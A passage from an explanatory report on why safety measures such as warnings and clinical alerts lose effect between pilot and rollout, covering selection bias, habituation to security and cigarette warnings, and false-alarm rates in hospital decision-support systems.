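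Academic trials tended to have more willing participants and narrower outcomes than government ones. Adjusting for these differences reduced the gap between the two groups from 5.7 to 3.0 points. This evidence is only correlational, since the 123 trials differed in many other ways. The UCLA evidence on substitution is much stronger because it compares several outcomes of one randomised message.

This explanation accounts for nearly half of the gap and publication bias for about 70 per cent, so the two cannot be added. The teams used different sets of trials and different models, and academic trials tended to be both small and narrow in what they counted. Saccardo and colleagues found that willingness and outcome measures still mattered after correcting for publication bias, but they did not establish how much the two explanations overlap. A forecaster who applies the full discount for each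 would probably correct too much.

### The sites that agree to a trial

Opower, an American company, sends letters that compare a household's electricity use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. Nearly every utility that bought the service ran it as a randomised trial. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) compares the results of all 111 trials that began before February 2013, covering 8.6 million households, so publication bias could not affect the comparison.

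The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7 per cent at the first ten sites and by an average of 1.26 per cent, about three-quarters as much, at the next 101. Allcott used data from the 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the later average, with two methods of adjusting for differences such as house size and electric heating. The predictions were 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high, and the second was less accurate than making no adjustment. More of the later homes had electric heating, which is associated with larger savings, so adjusting for this raised the forecast when it should have been lowered.

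The early sites differed from later ones in ways that household data did not capture. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas joined sooner, and their customers responded more. Investor-owned utilities, whose customers responded less, mostly waited until others had good results or state rules on saving energy became stricter. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users and added lighter users later, which seems to have been the only deliberate targeting. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten, and had little idea where the letters would work best.

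An even earlier experiment, which inspired the letters, had an effect three to six times as large as the effect at the first ten Opower sites. In that experiment, researchers hand-delivered the comparisons to about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb.

A similar bias in surgical trials can lead to deaths. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation on hardened arteries in the neck, and admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. The operation did well in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. According to research that Allcott describes, death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and some of their patients might have done better with drugs.

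Site selection can also make a pilot result too low. An organisation keen to test a new safety measure may already have several others, which leaves less harm for the new one to prevent. A pilot at high-risk sites, however, overstates the share of alerts that will point to a real danger elsewhere. A forecaster therefore needs to know why the pilot sites took part before deciding whether to adjust the result up or down.

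### The people who sign up

List (2026), in *Two Selection Problems, One Bias Term*, works out how much volunteering can distort a trial. If the people who expect to gain most are the most likely to join, the trial overstates the average effect in the population by

*ρ* × *σ* × *λ*(*p*).

Here *ρ* is the correlation between how much a person benefits and how inclined they are to join, *σ* is the standard deviation of the benefit across people, and *p* is the share of those invited who join. The last term, *λ*, is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off for joining, divided by the area beyond it. The same kind of ratio gave the average significant estimate in the warning example, because both cases involve only the upper part of a distribution.

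List assumes a modest correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation equal to the average effect. If half of those invited join, *λ* is 0.80, and a true effect of 10 per cent appears as

10 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.80) = 12.4 per cent.

It appears as 15.3 per cent if one in ten joins and as 17.3 per cent if one in fifty does. These figures illustrate the size of the bias under assumed values, and there would be no bias if the correlation were zero. The correlation can be zero when an invitation is so vague that nobody can guess what they would gain, provided that people with time to spare do not also benefit more.

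Volunteers are the right people to study if the final programme will also be voluntary, on similar terms. But regulators and companies apply many safety measures to everyone. The brake lamp trials avoided volunteer bias because the motorists behind the fleet cars had not volunteered.

A trial can also rest on a wrong assumption about how people will use a product. *Will It Scale?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a smart thermostat that was supposed to save energy by adjusting itself when nobody was home. The savings did not appear at scale, and a team that included List found that most customers had undone the energy-saving settings. Engineers could have learned this earlier by testing the thermostat with customers' own settings as well as the ideal ones.

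### Corrections and their weaknesses

The easiest correction is to shrink the pilot estimate towards what we would expect from earlier trials. Van Zwet and colleagues do this using the distribution of results in their 23,747 trials. Their method shrinks an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 2 to about 3.4. That is closer to the true effect of 2 in the example, but still too high, because the method allows for the possibility that the trial had more power than it did. The main weakness is the assumption that a new trial resembles past ones. A warning label may have little in common with the average medical treatment, and there may be too few earlier trials of warning labels to use instead.

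Gelman and Carlin recommend choosing a realistic effect size from outside evidence and calculating how much a statistically significant result would exaggerate it. They say that finding this effect size is the largest challenge. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman has since called such calculations mainly rhetorical and not a method he would use in practice. The calculations are still a quick way to check whether a striking result could have come from a small effect.

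A second trial provides new data, so selection does not exaggerate its result as long as the organisers report it whatever the outcome. They should base its size on the shrunken estimate, or it may have too few participants to detect the effect. But repeating a trial at the same kind of site repeats the site bias. Ten replications of Opower's programme, covering hundreds of thousands of households across the country, still gave too high a forecast.

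Choosing sites at random avoids that bias. When Allcott simulated this with the Opower results, even a fairly small number of random sites gave a good estimate of the overall average. When sites were instead added in the order they joined, the estimate did not approach the same accuracy until all but the last 10 to 30 were included. But it is hard to get randomly chosen sites to agree. Organisers of an American evaluation of job training hoped to pick sites at random, but they approached 200 and only 16 took part. A company testing a feature in its own product can do this more easily, because it can draw users at random from everyone who will later get the feature.

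When people must sign up for a trial, List suggests comparing those who join with everyone invited. This can reveal differences in age or income, but not in how much people stand to benefit. Researchers can learn more by offering randomly chosen people more money to take part and checking whether the extra recruits respond differently. List prefers to run the trial in people's normal surroundings without telling them about it, which removes the sign-up stage but is not always feasible or appropriate.

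Preregistration, which means recording the outcomes and analysis before seeing the data, makes it harder to pick the most flattering result afterwards. It does not oblige anyone to publish a disappointing result, and it can commit researchers to an outcome that is too narrow. The UCLA team, for example, had not preregistered the four-week statewide figure that revealed much of the substitution. Registering several outcomes, from narrow to broad, would reduce this problem, but only 3 of the 65 academic trials that Saccardo and colleagues examined measured their main outcome at more than one level of breadth.

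All these corrections estimate what a measure would have done across the whole population at the time of the pilot. They remove apparent decline but contain no information about how people will respond later. Shrinking the brake lamp's 35 per cent effect by van Zwet and colleagues' method, using the rough margin of error for the trials, reduces it to about 28 per cent, still well above the 8.5 per cent measured in 1987. A larger or more representative trial in the 1970s would have given a better estimate of how drivers reacted to an unfamiliar lamp, but it could not have shown how they would react after seeing it thousands of times.

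## Measure how the response changes with repeated exposure

People may respond less to a warning the hundredth time they encounter it than the first because they are tired, have decided that the danger is small, no longer find the warning new, or have habituated to it. The forecast depends on the cause. Rest restores a tired person's response, and a new design may restore a habituated person's, but someone who has concluded that the warning is usually wrong will probably keep ignoring it.

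### The signs of habituation

Psychologists have studied habituation for more than 80 years and broadly agree on ten regularities, which Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, go through one by one. The basic one is that the response falls with repetition, often steeply at first, and then levels off at zero or somewhere above it. All four explanations predict a fall, so a falling response alone does not identify the cause. Three other signs are more useful, because the explanations predict different results:

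| Test | Habituation | Tiredness | Changed belief about the danger | Passing novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the warning for some days | Partial recovery | Recovery | Little recovery | Little recovery |
| Change its look but keep its meaning | Recovery | No recovery | No recovery | Recovery |
| Show a similar-looking warning about another danger | Weak response | Weak response to everything | Normal response | Weak response |

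The usual way to test whether tiredness explains a declining response is to change the stimulus. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes rats that could switch on a light at the front of their chamber and did so less and less over half an hour. When the light came on at the rear instead, they responded more than they had at the start, which tired animals would not have done.

Habituation is a simple kind of learning, so the table contrasts it specifically with learning about the danger. Novelty is the hardest other explanation to separate from habituation, because a new design revives the response in both cases. A short break helps distinguish them, since few people forget over a weekend that they have seen a warning before. Another test is to show the warning at different rates to two groups over the same weeks. More frequent showings make habituation faster or deeper, whereas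 curiosity that fades with time should fade equally in both groups.

Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues use computer simulations to explain why the response usually recovers only partly after a break. In their model, a recent showing leaves the stimulus active in memory, which weakens the response to the next one until the memory fades. With repeated showings, people also learn to associate the stimulus with the place where it appears and expect it there, and this association survives the break. If the model is right, people who got used to a warning in a laboratory may respond more strongly when they see it at their own desks.

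### Early experiments with changing warnings

Software designers can exploit the response to a changed stimulus by changing how a warning looks each time it appears. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reviews 11 experiments on habituation to security warnings, some of which varied the warning's appearance. Seven inferred habituation from what users did or said without measuring it, and none of the 11 lasted longer than one session.

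Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) moved a warning's buttons to random positions, and users ignored the message less often in risky situations. But moving the buttons may have disrupted a habit instead of restoring attention. Vance and colleagues explain that a habit is an automatic response to a cue, such as clicking where the "OK" button always is, while habituation is a loss of attention that requires no action.

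Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same message many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14 per cent noticed the change immediately. In a second experiment in 2014, the team varied how often the message appeared. Showing it more often cut the share who noticed the change immediately to a third.

In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) tested 12 variations of a warning on 25 people in a brain scanner to find which best resist habituation. A warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom held attention best. In a second experiment, 80 people saw these four variations on their own computers. Their mouse movements, a rough measure of attention, showed less habituation than with ordinary warnings. Neither experiment tested whether people kept obeying the warnings over days or weeks.

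### Five days in a brain scanner

Vance and colleagues therefore ran two longer experiments. They recruited 16 people for the first and analysed data from 15 because of a scanner fault. Each participant spent about half an hour in the scanner at the same time on five consecutive days, while a camera tracked their eyes. They saw each of 40 security warnings four times a day. Half always looked the same, and the other half appeared once a day in each of the four designs that had worked best before. Participants rated how severe each warning was, but had no decision to make about it.

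The 260 images a day also included ordinary software screens, 20 of them new each day. Tiredness should weaken the response to both new and repeated images, so the researchers used the new screens as a baseline to look for a decline specific to the repeated images. They found this decline in brain areas that process vision.

The eye-tracking data show that participants habituated to the warnings during each day and partly recovered overnight. The average number of fixations, or times a participant's eyes came to rest on an image, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of 19 per cent. Within a day, fixations fell by about 0.25 with each repetition of a warning, or about 0.76 between the first and fourth showings. Participants regained 0.37 overnight, about half of the day's loss, so they started the next day roughly 0.4 fixations lower, which matches the decline in the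 daily averages.

Changing the design slowed the loss by about a third within a day but by only about a fifth across the five days. It did not strengthen the overnight recovery, although Vance and colleagues had predicted that it would, and the brain scans showed no strengthening either. The scans showed recovery in nearly every relevant area on the second to fourth days and none on the fifth, but with 15 participants that difference could easily be chance.

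### Three weeks of app warnings

In the second experiment, the researchers built an app store and told students that an unrelated company ran it. On each of 15 weekdays, the students had to install and rank three apps on their own phones. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Some were harmless, such as setting an alarm, but others were risky, such as deleting photos or selling the user's browsing data. The researchers instructed students never to install an app that requested a risky permission, and students had to pass a quiz on which permissions were risky.

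Of the 134 students who started, 32 dropped out in the first half. The other 102 saw an average of 4.7 warnings a weekday, about a third of them with a risky request. For one group the warning always looked the same. For the other it changed every time, drawing on 16 designs, half of them animated, and the researchers brought in a fresh set of four every four days. The table gives the percentage of risky apps that students refused:

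| Warning design | Students | Start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 55 | 87 | 55 |
| Changing | 47 | 87 | 76 |
| Both groups | 102 | 87 | 64 |

Refusals recovered after a break here too. The odds of refusing a risky app were about 2.2 times as high when a student had gone at least a day without warnings. Vance and colleagues treat this as statistically significant based on a one-sided test, but it falls just short of significance on the usual two-sided test.

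The students may also have learned that the warnings were empty, because nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app. That would be a change in belief about the danger, not habituation. Vance and colleagues reply that both groups had the same harmless experience, yet the response declined much less in the group with changing warnings. At the end, students still rated the risky requests 6.0 on a seven-point scale of worry, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones.

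The reply is good but incomplete. A student who refuses a risky app never finds out that it was harmless, so the group that refused more had fewer chances to learn this. A small early loss of attention could then grow into a changed belief. Students could also still dislike an app deleting their photos but doubt that these apps would do it. Habituation probably explains much of the 32-point fall with the fixed design, but the experiment cannot show exactly how much.

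### Does a changing design prevent the decline or delay it?

Refusals also fell in the group with changing warnings, by 11 points in three weeks. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each warning lowered the log odds of refusal (the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of installing) by 0.027 with the fixed design and by 0.012 with the changing one. The decline was therefore less than half as fast with the changing design.

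On this evidence, changing the warning's design slowed the decline in refusals but did not stop it. If both trends continued, refusals would fall from the model's starting level to 55 per cent after about 70 fixed warnings, or three working weeks, and after about 157 changing warnings, or nearly seven weeks. The margin of error for the changing warnings is wide, from about four weeks to 19, and the trend might level off before refusals fall that far.

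In research on habituation, a different stimulus can revive the response to a familiar one, but the revival weakens each time the different stimulus is repeated. Users who see enough jiggling red boxes may likewise get used to jiggling red boxes in general. The experiment's sixteen designs lasted three weeks, and participants were still seeing new ones near the end. A product that people use for years would need many more designs or have to repeat old ones.

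### How cigarette warnings wear out

Warnings on cigarette packs provide a much longer record. Smokers see them many times a day for years, and the International Tobacco Control surveys have repeatedly measured their attention by asking how often they notice or read the warnings. The surveys also ask whether the warnings make smokers think about the risks or about quitting, and whether smokers ever forgo a cigarette because of them.

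Canada introduced pictorial cigarette warnings in 2001, while the United States had small text warnings. In *Changes in effectiveness of cigarette health warnings over time*, Hitchman, Driezen and colleagues (2014) followed 5,309 smokers in Canada and 6,412 in the United States from 2002 to 2011. An index of the warnings' impact fell significantly in both countries and fell more in Canada, but the Canadian warnings had more impact than the American ones throughout the nine years. Comparing only the rates of decline would therefore have favored the less effective American warnings.

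The American decline is surprising because those warnings had been on packs for 17 years when the surveys began, and habituation should have levelled off long before. Some other change, such as in who still smoked, may have lowered the survey responses in both countries. If so, habituation doesn't explain all of the Canadian decline either.

Rotating cigarette warnings seems to have done little to slow their loss of impact. Australia introduced pictorial warnings in 2006 in two sets that alternate on packs. *Longer term impact of cigarette package warnings in Australia* (Li, Borland and colleagues, 2015) compared them with British text warnings and Canadian pictorial ones for up to five years after each country's change. The impact declined in all three countries, and the two rotating sets did not appear to wear out more slowly than a single set. On most measures, the decline was similar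 in Australia and Britain. Li and colleagues suggest that a warning's size may matter more than its type in preventing wear-out. The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because the countries' labels differed in several ways, but it fits the view that switching between familiar designs does less to prevent wear-out than introducing new ones.

Canada's complete revision of its cigarette warnings in 2012 had more effect. It replaced the pictures and enlarged the warnings from half to three-quarters of the front and back of the pack. Green's *Investigating the Impact of the 2012 Canadian Graphic Health Warning Label Revisions* used surveys of 5,929 smokers from 2002 to 2014. After the revision, significantly more of them noticed the warnings often and thought a lot about the risks and about quitting, which reversed the earlier wear-out. Because the pictures and the size changed together,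 the surveys cannot separate their effects. The surveys also ended about two years after the revision, too soon to show how long the improvement lasted.

### Attention and behaviour

Smokers' behaviour did not closely track their attention to the warnings. Although attention had recovered after the 2012 revision, Green found no significant change in intentions to quit or in quitting behaviour other than sustained quitting, which increased. Calls to the telephone quitline more than doubled, but the revision had also put the quitline's number on the packs, so the increase may have had little to do with the pictures. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that British smokers noticed and read their warnings more than Australians or Canadians did, but were no more likely to think about the risks or forgo a cigarette.

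Attention can also fall while other responses grow. *Over time impacts of pictorial health warning labels* examined the first two years after new labels appeared in countries including Canada, where packs also contained printed inserts, and Australia, which introduced plain packaging at the same time. Smokers paid less attention to the warnings over time, but they thought more about the risks and skipped more cigarettes. These increases were larger among people with higher incomes or more education. Smokers may remember a warning's message after reading it only a few times, and computer users may recognise a warning at a glance and still do the safe thing. A drop in glances or clicks is therefore poor evidence that a measure has stopped working.

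Few studies connect the labels to smoking itself. *The effect of graphic cigarette warning labels on smoking behavior* (Azagba and Sharaf, 2013) analysed a Canadian national survey from 1998 to 2008, which covered years before and after the pictures were introduced. It found that the warnings significantly affected both the share of people who smoked and attempts to quit. The odds of an attempt rose by about a third, with a 95 per cent interval from 19 to 49 per cent. This suggests that the labels changed behaviour over several years, but a single average for the period does not show whether the effect was shrinking. A before-and-after comparison also cannot easily isolate the effect of the labels. Tobacco in Australia's *Evidence about effects of health warnings* cites the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which sees serious problems with attributing national trends to any one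 tobacco policy, partly because governments often introduce several at once.

### The response curve

Three numbers summarise a response that falls and then levels off: the starting level *S*, the floor *F*, and the number of exposures *h* that it takes to halve the distance between the current response and the floor. After *n* exposures, the response is

*r*(*n*) = *F* + (*S* − *F*) × 2^(−*n*/*h*).

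For a forecast, *r* should be the extra response the warning causes. Raw compliance makes the remaining share look too high, because some people would have been careful anyway. The app experiment had no group without warnings, so its percentages are raw compliance.

Suppose warnings A and B each raise safe choices by 80 percentage points at first. With repeated exposure, A's effect falls toward 30 points, and the gap between its current effect and that floor halves every 50 exposures. B's effect falls toward zero, halving every 80 exposures.

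| Earlier exposures | Warning A | Warning B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 | 68 | 67 |
| 50 | 55 | 52 |
| 150 | 36 | 22 |
| 300 | 31 | 6 |

In a pilot with 20 exposures per person, both warnings would have an average effect of 74 points, and both effects would be declining at almost the same rate when it ended. No pilot of ordinary size could distinguish an effect of 68 points from one of 67. In the long run, A's effect would level off at 30 points, or 41 per cent of its pilot average, while B's would fall to zero. The short pilot measures the starting level well and the early slope roughly, but the share of the effect that remains depends mostly on the level at which the effect stops falling.

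The security experiments and the cigarette surveys covered different parts of this curve. Vance and colleagues measured the initial response and its early decline, but three weeks was too short to show whether the response levels off, and the model they fitted doesn't include a lower limit. The Canadian surveys covered nine years but began about a year after the new labels appeared, so they missed smokers' first reactions and probably the steepest part of the decline.

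An average curve can also hide large differences between people. A floor of 30 points could mean that everyone responds a little or that a minority always responds fully. In the app experiment, differences between students explained more of the variation in refusals than the number of warnings and the design combined. By plotting the curve separately for each user, or at least for light and heavy users, a team can tell whether the people in the most danger are the ones who have stopped responding.

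To find the floor, a pilot has to run for several halvings. For warning A, that means at least 150 exposures per person, or 30 working weeks at one a day. Showing the warning more often would shorten the pilot, but it also speeds up or deepens habituation and leaves less time for recovery. Vance and colleagues consider laboratory sessions a useful stand-in for real use because the general pattern of decline was similar in both of their experiments. That similarity supports using a compressed trial to compare two designs, but not applying the floor it measures to people who will see the warning once a week.

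## Count the alerts and false alarms people will face

People may ignore a warning because it is usually wrong, not because they have grown used to it, and ignoring it can be a reasonable way to save time.

Suppose a nurse needs two minutes to check an alert, and catching a real problem early saves ten minutes of work later. Checking saves time overall if more than 20 per cent of the alerts are real, and wastes it if fewer are. In general, checking is worthwhile when

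share of alerts that are real > cost of a check / benefit of catching a real problem.

An alert about a danger that could kill a patient is worth checking even if only one in a hundred such alerts is right, because the benefit is so large. The rule therefore justifies ignoring many alerts about minor problems but very few about serious ones. When the two kinds look alike on the screen, though, people who have learned to ignore the minor alerts may ignore the serious ones too.

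### From a pilot ward to a whole hospital

The share of alerts that point to a real danger is their positive predictive value. It depends on how common the danger is (*p*), on the alert's sensitivity (*Se*, the share of dangerous cases that set it off) and on its specificity (*Sp*, the share of safe cases that do not). Out of all cases, *p* × *Se* are dangerous and trigger an alert, while (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) are safe and trigger one anyway. So

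predictive value = *p* × *Se* / [*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)].

Take an alert with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent. A hospital pilots it on a ward where 20 per cent of patients are in danger, then extends it to the whole hospital, where 2 per cent are. For every 1,000 patients:

| | Pilot ward | Whole hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in danger | 200 | 20 |
| True alerts | 180 | 18 |
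| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Predictive value | 69% | 16% |

The software still catches nine in ten dangerous cases, but each true alert now comes with more than five false ones. For nearly one new user in five, the first ten alerts will all be false (0.845^10 ≈ 0.19).

If staff respond by checking 40 per cent of alerts instead of the 80 per cent they checked on the ward, the alert will lead them to 36 per cent of dangerous cases instead of 72 per cent. It will lose half its relative effect, even though its accuracy is unchanged and staff have not become habituated to it.

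To keep the predictive value at 69 per cent across the hospital without missing more cases, the developers would have to raise specificity from 90 to 99.2 per cent. Raising the score at which the alert fires is easier, but the alert then misses more cases. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, describe a machine-learning tool from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, that predicts which patients on ordinary wards will die or need intensive care. At a cut-off of 41, the tool caught 50 per cent of cases, and 6 per cent of its alerts were right. At a cut-off of 54, 14 per cent of its alerts were right, but it caught only 24 per cent of cases.

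### How often clinical alerts are right

Epic's sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a specificity of 83 per cent when researchers tested it at the University of Michigan, where 6.6 per cent of patients had sepsis. The formula gives a predictive value of 12 per cent, which matches the figure Patel and colleagues list.

The formula depends on accuracy figures, which can also change between hospitals. Patel and colleagues compared models by the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher score than a patient without it, which would be 50 per cent for a coin flip. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent for the sepsis model, but the pooled result from outside tests was 65 per cent. In one group of nine hospitals, the figure was 72 per cent at a hospital where 4 per cent of patients had sepsis, but only 54 and 56 per cent at the two where 12 per cent did. A forecaster who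 adjusted only for how common sepsis was would have expected the alerts to be most reliable at those two hospitals.

Older systems that follow fixed rules also produce many irrelevant alerts. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) examined drug alerts for 160 patients at a German university hospital. The hospital had already switched off 12 of the system's 19 types of check, but the system still produced 1,799 alerts. Pharmacists reviewed 647 of them, including every alert that the system classed as severe. Of the 647, they judged 535 factually correct but only 105 (16 per cent) relevant to the patient. For example, an alert that two drugs together can raise potassium is correct but of little use if the patient's potassium is normal. The pharmacists also intervened 158 times without a prompt from the system.

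Machine learning can produce much better alerts than the sepsis results suggest. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes MedAware, a commercial product that looks for probable drug errors. At two academic medical centres in Boston, reviewers found 79.7 per cent of a random sample of its alerts clinically valid. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, it produced about a hundredth as many alerts as the old rules, and they were five times as relevant. If that means the share of relevant alerts was five times as high, MedAware raised only about a twentieth as many relevant alerts in total. Sheba would need to know what the missing alerts were about before concluding that patients were safer.

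### How clinicians respond

Hospitals record an override when clinicians dismiss an alert and continue with the order. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports override rates from 46 to 96 per cent in 23 studies. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports a rate of 95 per cent at two Saudi hospitals, where every 100 inpatient drug orders triggered 323 alerts.

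Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for such rates. The first was that overloaded clinicians cannot pick out the useful messages when there are too many, especially if many are uninformative. The second was that clinicians respond less after repeated exposure to alerts. The researchers analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The median clinician received about 4,200 reminders about recommended care a year and accepted 19 per cent of them. The same clinicians received nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted fewer than 1 per cent.

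The results supported overload as the explanation. The acceptance rate was 30 per cent lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 per cent lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits made no difference. Of six new reminders with enough data, only one, for flu vaccination, started with a high acceptance rate that then fell. Late in the season, many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

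Six reminders are too few to rule out a decline in response, and clinicians who already receive thousands of similar messages may not regard a new one as novel. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised study in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. The link with repeats is also uncertain, because a clinician who ignores a reminder about an overdue test will probably see it again at the next visit. Ignoring reminders may therefore cause repeats as well as result from them.

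Controlled trials give a more reliable estimate of what alerts achieve. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) pooled 122 trials with 1.2 million patients in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*. On-screen advice raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 4.0 to 7.6), from a typical 39 per cent to about 45. In the 30 trials that reported yes-or-no clinical results, such as reaching a blood pressure target, the median improvement was 0.3 points. The smaller trials found effects 3.7 points larger than the others, which would be expected if selection had inflated some of those effects.

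*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) sounds more positive, reporting better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. But that count doesn't show how large the benefits were, and Kwan and colleagues' average is favourable too. Few studies record how often clinicians use the advice. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) put average uptake at 34 per cent, but only 12 per cent of otherwise eligible studies reported it. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a disappointing trial tested bad advice or good advice that clinicians ignored.

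### Why alerts that work alone compete together

Each trial in Kwan and colleagues' analysis compared a decision support system with usual care, so it estimated the effect of adding that system to whatever was already on the screen. A hospital that adopts 20 alerts because each succeeded in a trial cannot expect the sum of the 20 effects, because the same people must read all of them.

False alarms take up people's time and can also make them trust other alerts less. Suppose a doctor in a pilot sees one new alert a day, and half of these alerts are real. After rollout, the doctor sees it among 20 other daily alerts, of which 5 per cent are real. On average, 1.5 of the 21 daily alerts are now real, or 7 per cent. A doctor who cannot distinguish the new alert at a glance will treat it as one that is right 7 per cent of the time.

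The next table uses Ancker and colleagues' estimate to show how much this competition could reduce acceptance. It assumes that clinicians accept 20 per cent of reminders when they receive three per visit, which is close to the medians in the study, and applies the 30 per cent drop for each extra reminder.

| Reminders per visit | Acceptance rate (%) | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 41 |
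| 2 | 29 | 57 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 14 | 56 |
| 5 | 10 | 49 |
| 6 | 7 | 41 |

On these figures, adding a fourth reminder reduces the total number that clinicians act on, and they act on no more reminders when given six than when given one. The calculation assumes that a difference between clinicians reflects the effect of adding reminders, so the exact turning point is unreliable. But it shows how an alert could succeed in its own trial and still make the whole system worse.

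Direct evidence that alerts compete for attention is mixed. Ancker and colleagues describe a randomised trial of public health messages in which each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering the content by 41 per cent. They also describe a review of warnings about the blood thinner warfarin, in which the only predictor of inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts shown at the same time. But two other studies they cite found no link between the volume of alerts and the override rate. In their own data, clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, perhaps because their patients were sicker.

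### What happened when hospitals removed or ranked alerts

The best evidence comes from nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched in random order to a system that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. After adjustment, patients received 12 per cent fewer of those combinations (95 per cent interval 5 to 18). But only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so the result combines the effect of removing poor alerts at those five with the effect of introducing good ones at the other four.

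*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese university hospital where 81 per cent of the prescribers who answered a survey found the number of alerts excessive. The hospital removed two alerts that had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. One noted that a drug was powerful, and prescriptions of such drugs did not increase afterwards. The other warned that the hospital would be paid less for a prescription with seven or more drugs. The share of such prescriptions rose by half a percentage point after the alert was removed, so it had apparently had some effect, though it was unpopular. These prescribing rates can't show whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

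Removing alerts can lower the override rate even if staff respond to the remaining alerts exactly as before. When a children's hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts, the rate at which pharmacists overrode alerts fell from 93 to 86 per cent, according to Ancker and colleagues. The same fall would occur if pharmacists overrode 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86 per cent, without having changed their behaviour. The useful measure is the number of appropriate responses to the remaining alerts, before and after the removal.

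Ranking alerts by severity helps only if the ranking is accurate. In Bauer and colleagues' study, nearly all the alerts that the pharmacists reviewed carried the system's "severe" label, yet five in six were wrong or irrelevant. Some alerts need to be fixed rather than ranked lower. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an emergency department alert that fired by mistake when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record. If managers don't fix such faults, staff may work around them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports cases in which staff deliberately switched off or avoided alarms because nurses could not sustain the burden.

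Rare, specific alerts can keep their effect for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed a warning about painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down these drugs slowly. The alert fired only 2,361 times from 2020 to 2024, little more than once a day in total. Clinicians accepted between 60 and 66 per cent of the alerts every year, with no significant trend. They accepted more of the alerts for patients in greater danger, with 70 per cent accepted for those who break the drugs down most slowly and 61 per cent for those with a milder form of the problem.

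### Does a high override rate mean harm?

A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are missing dangers, because many overrides are correct. In the whole-hospital example, staff receive 116 alerts per 1,000 patients, and 98 are false. A doctor who recognises every false alarm overrides 84 per cent of the alerts and catches all 18 dangers. Another doctor may respond to alerts about as often as they turn out to be real, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. If this doctor cannot tell which alerts are real, the override rate is again 84 per cent, but the doctor catches only about 3 of the 18 dangers.

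Evidence from intensive care partly supports the objection. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), on the US government's patient safety website AHRQ PSNet, summarises a review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts that identified seven cases of drug harm. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found that a commercial system produced far more alerts and overrides than the hospital's own earlier system. It found no harm in the 43 overrides reviewed, but with a sample that small, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 7 per cent.

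By contrast, *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 289 overrides of warnings about drugs for patients with poor kidney function and judged only 29 per cent of them appropriate. A hospital therefore needs evidence about its own alerts.

In an **appropriateness review**, two pharmacists or doctors independently compare a sample of overrides with the patients' records, using written criteria. At a Boston hospital, reviewers of 2,448 overrides in intensive care agreed 92 per cent of the time and judged 82 per cent of the overrides appropriate. Possible or definite drug harm was about six times as common after the inappropriate overrides. The choice of criteria greatly affects the results. In Poly and colleagues' review, the share of appropriate overrides for drug interaction alerts ranged from 0 to 95 per cent. Reviewers should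 also examine accepted alerts, since a clinician who acts on a false alarm may withhold a drug the patient needs.

Real dangers may be too rare to show whether staff still respond to alerts about them. A hospital can insert test alerts with a known correct response, using simulated patients so that no real treatment depends on the answer. Staff should know that tests occur but not when. Ancker and colleagues describe a simulation in which clinicians under time pressure mishandled some alerts by acting without conscious thought.

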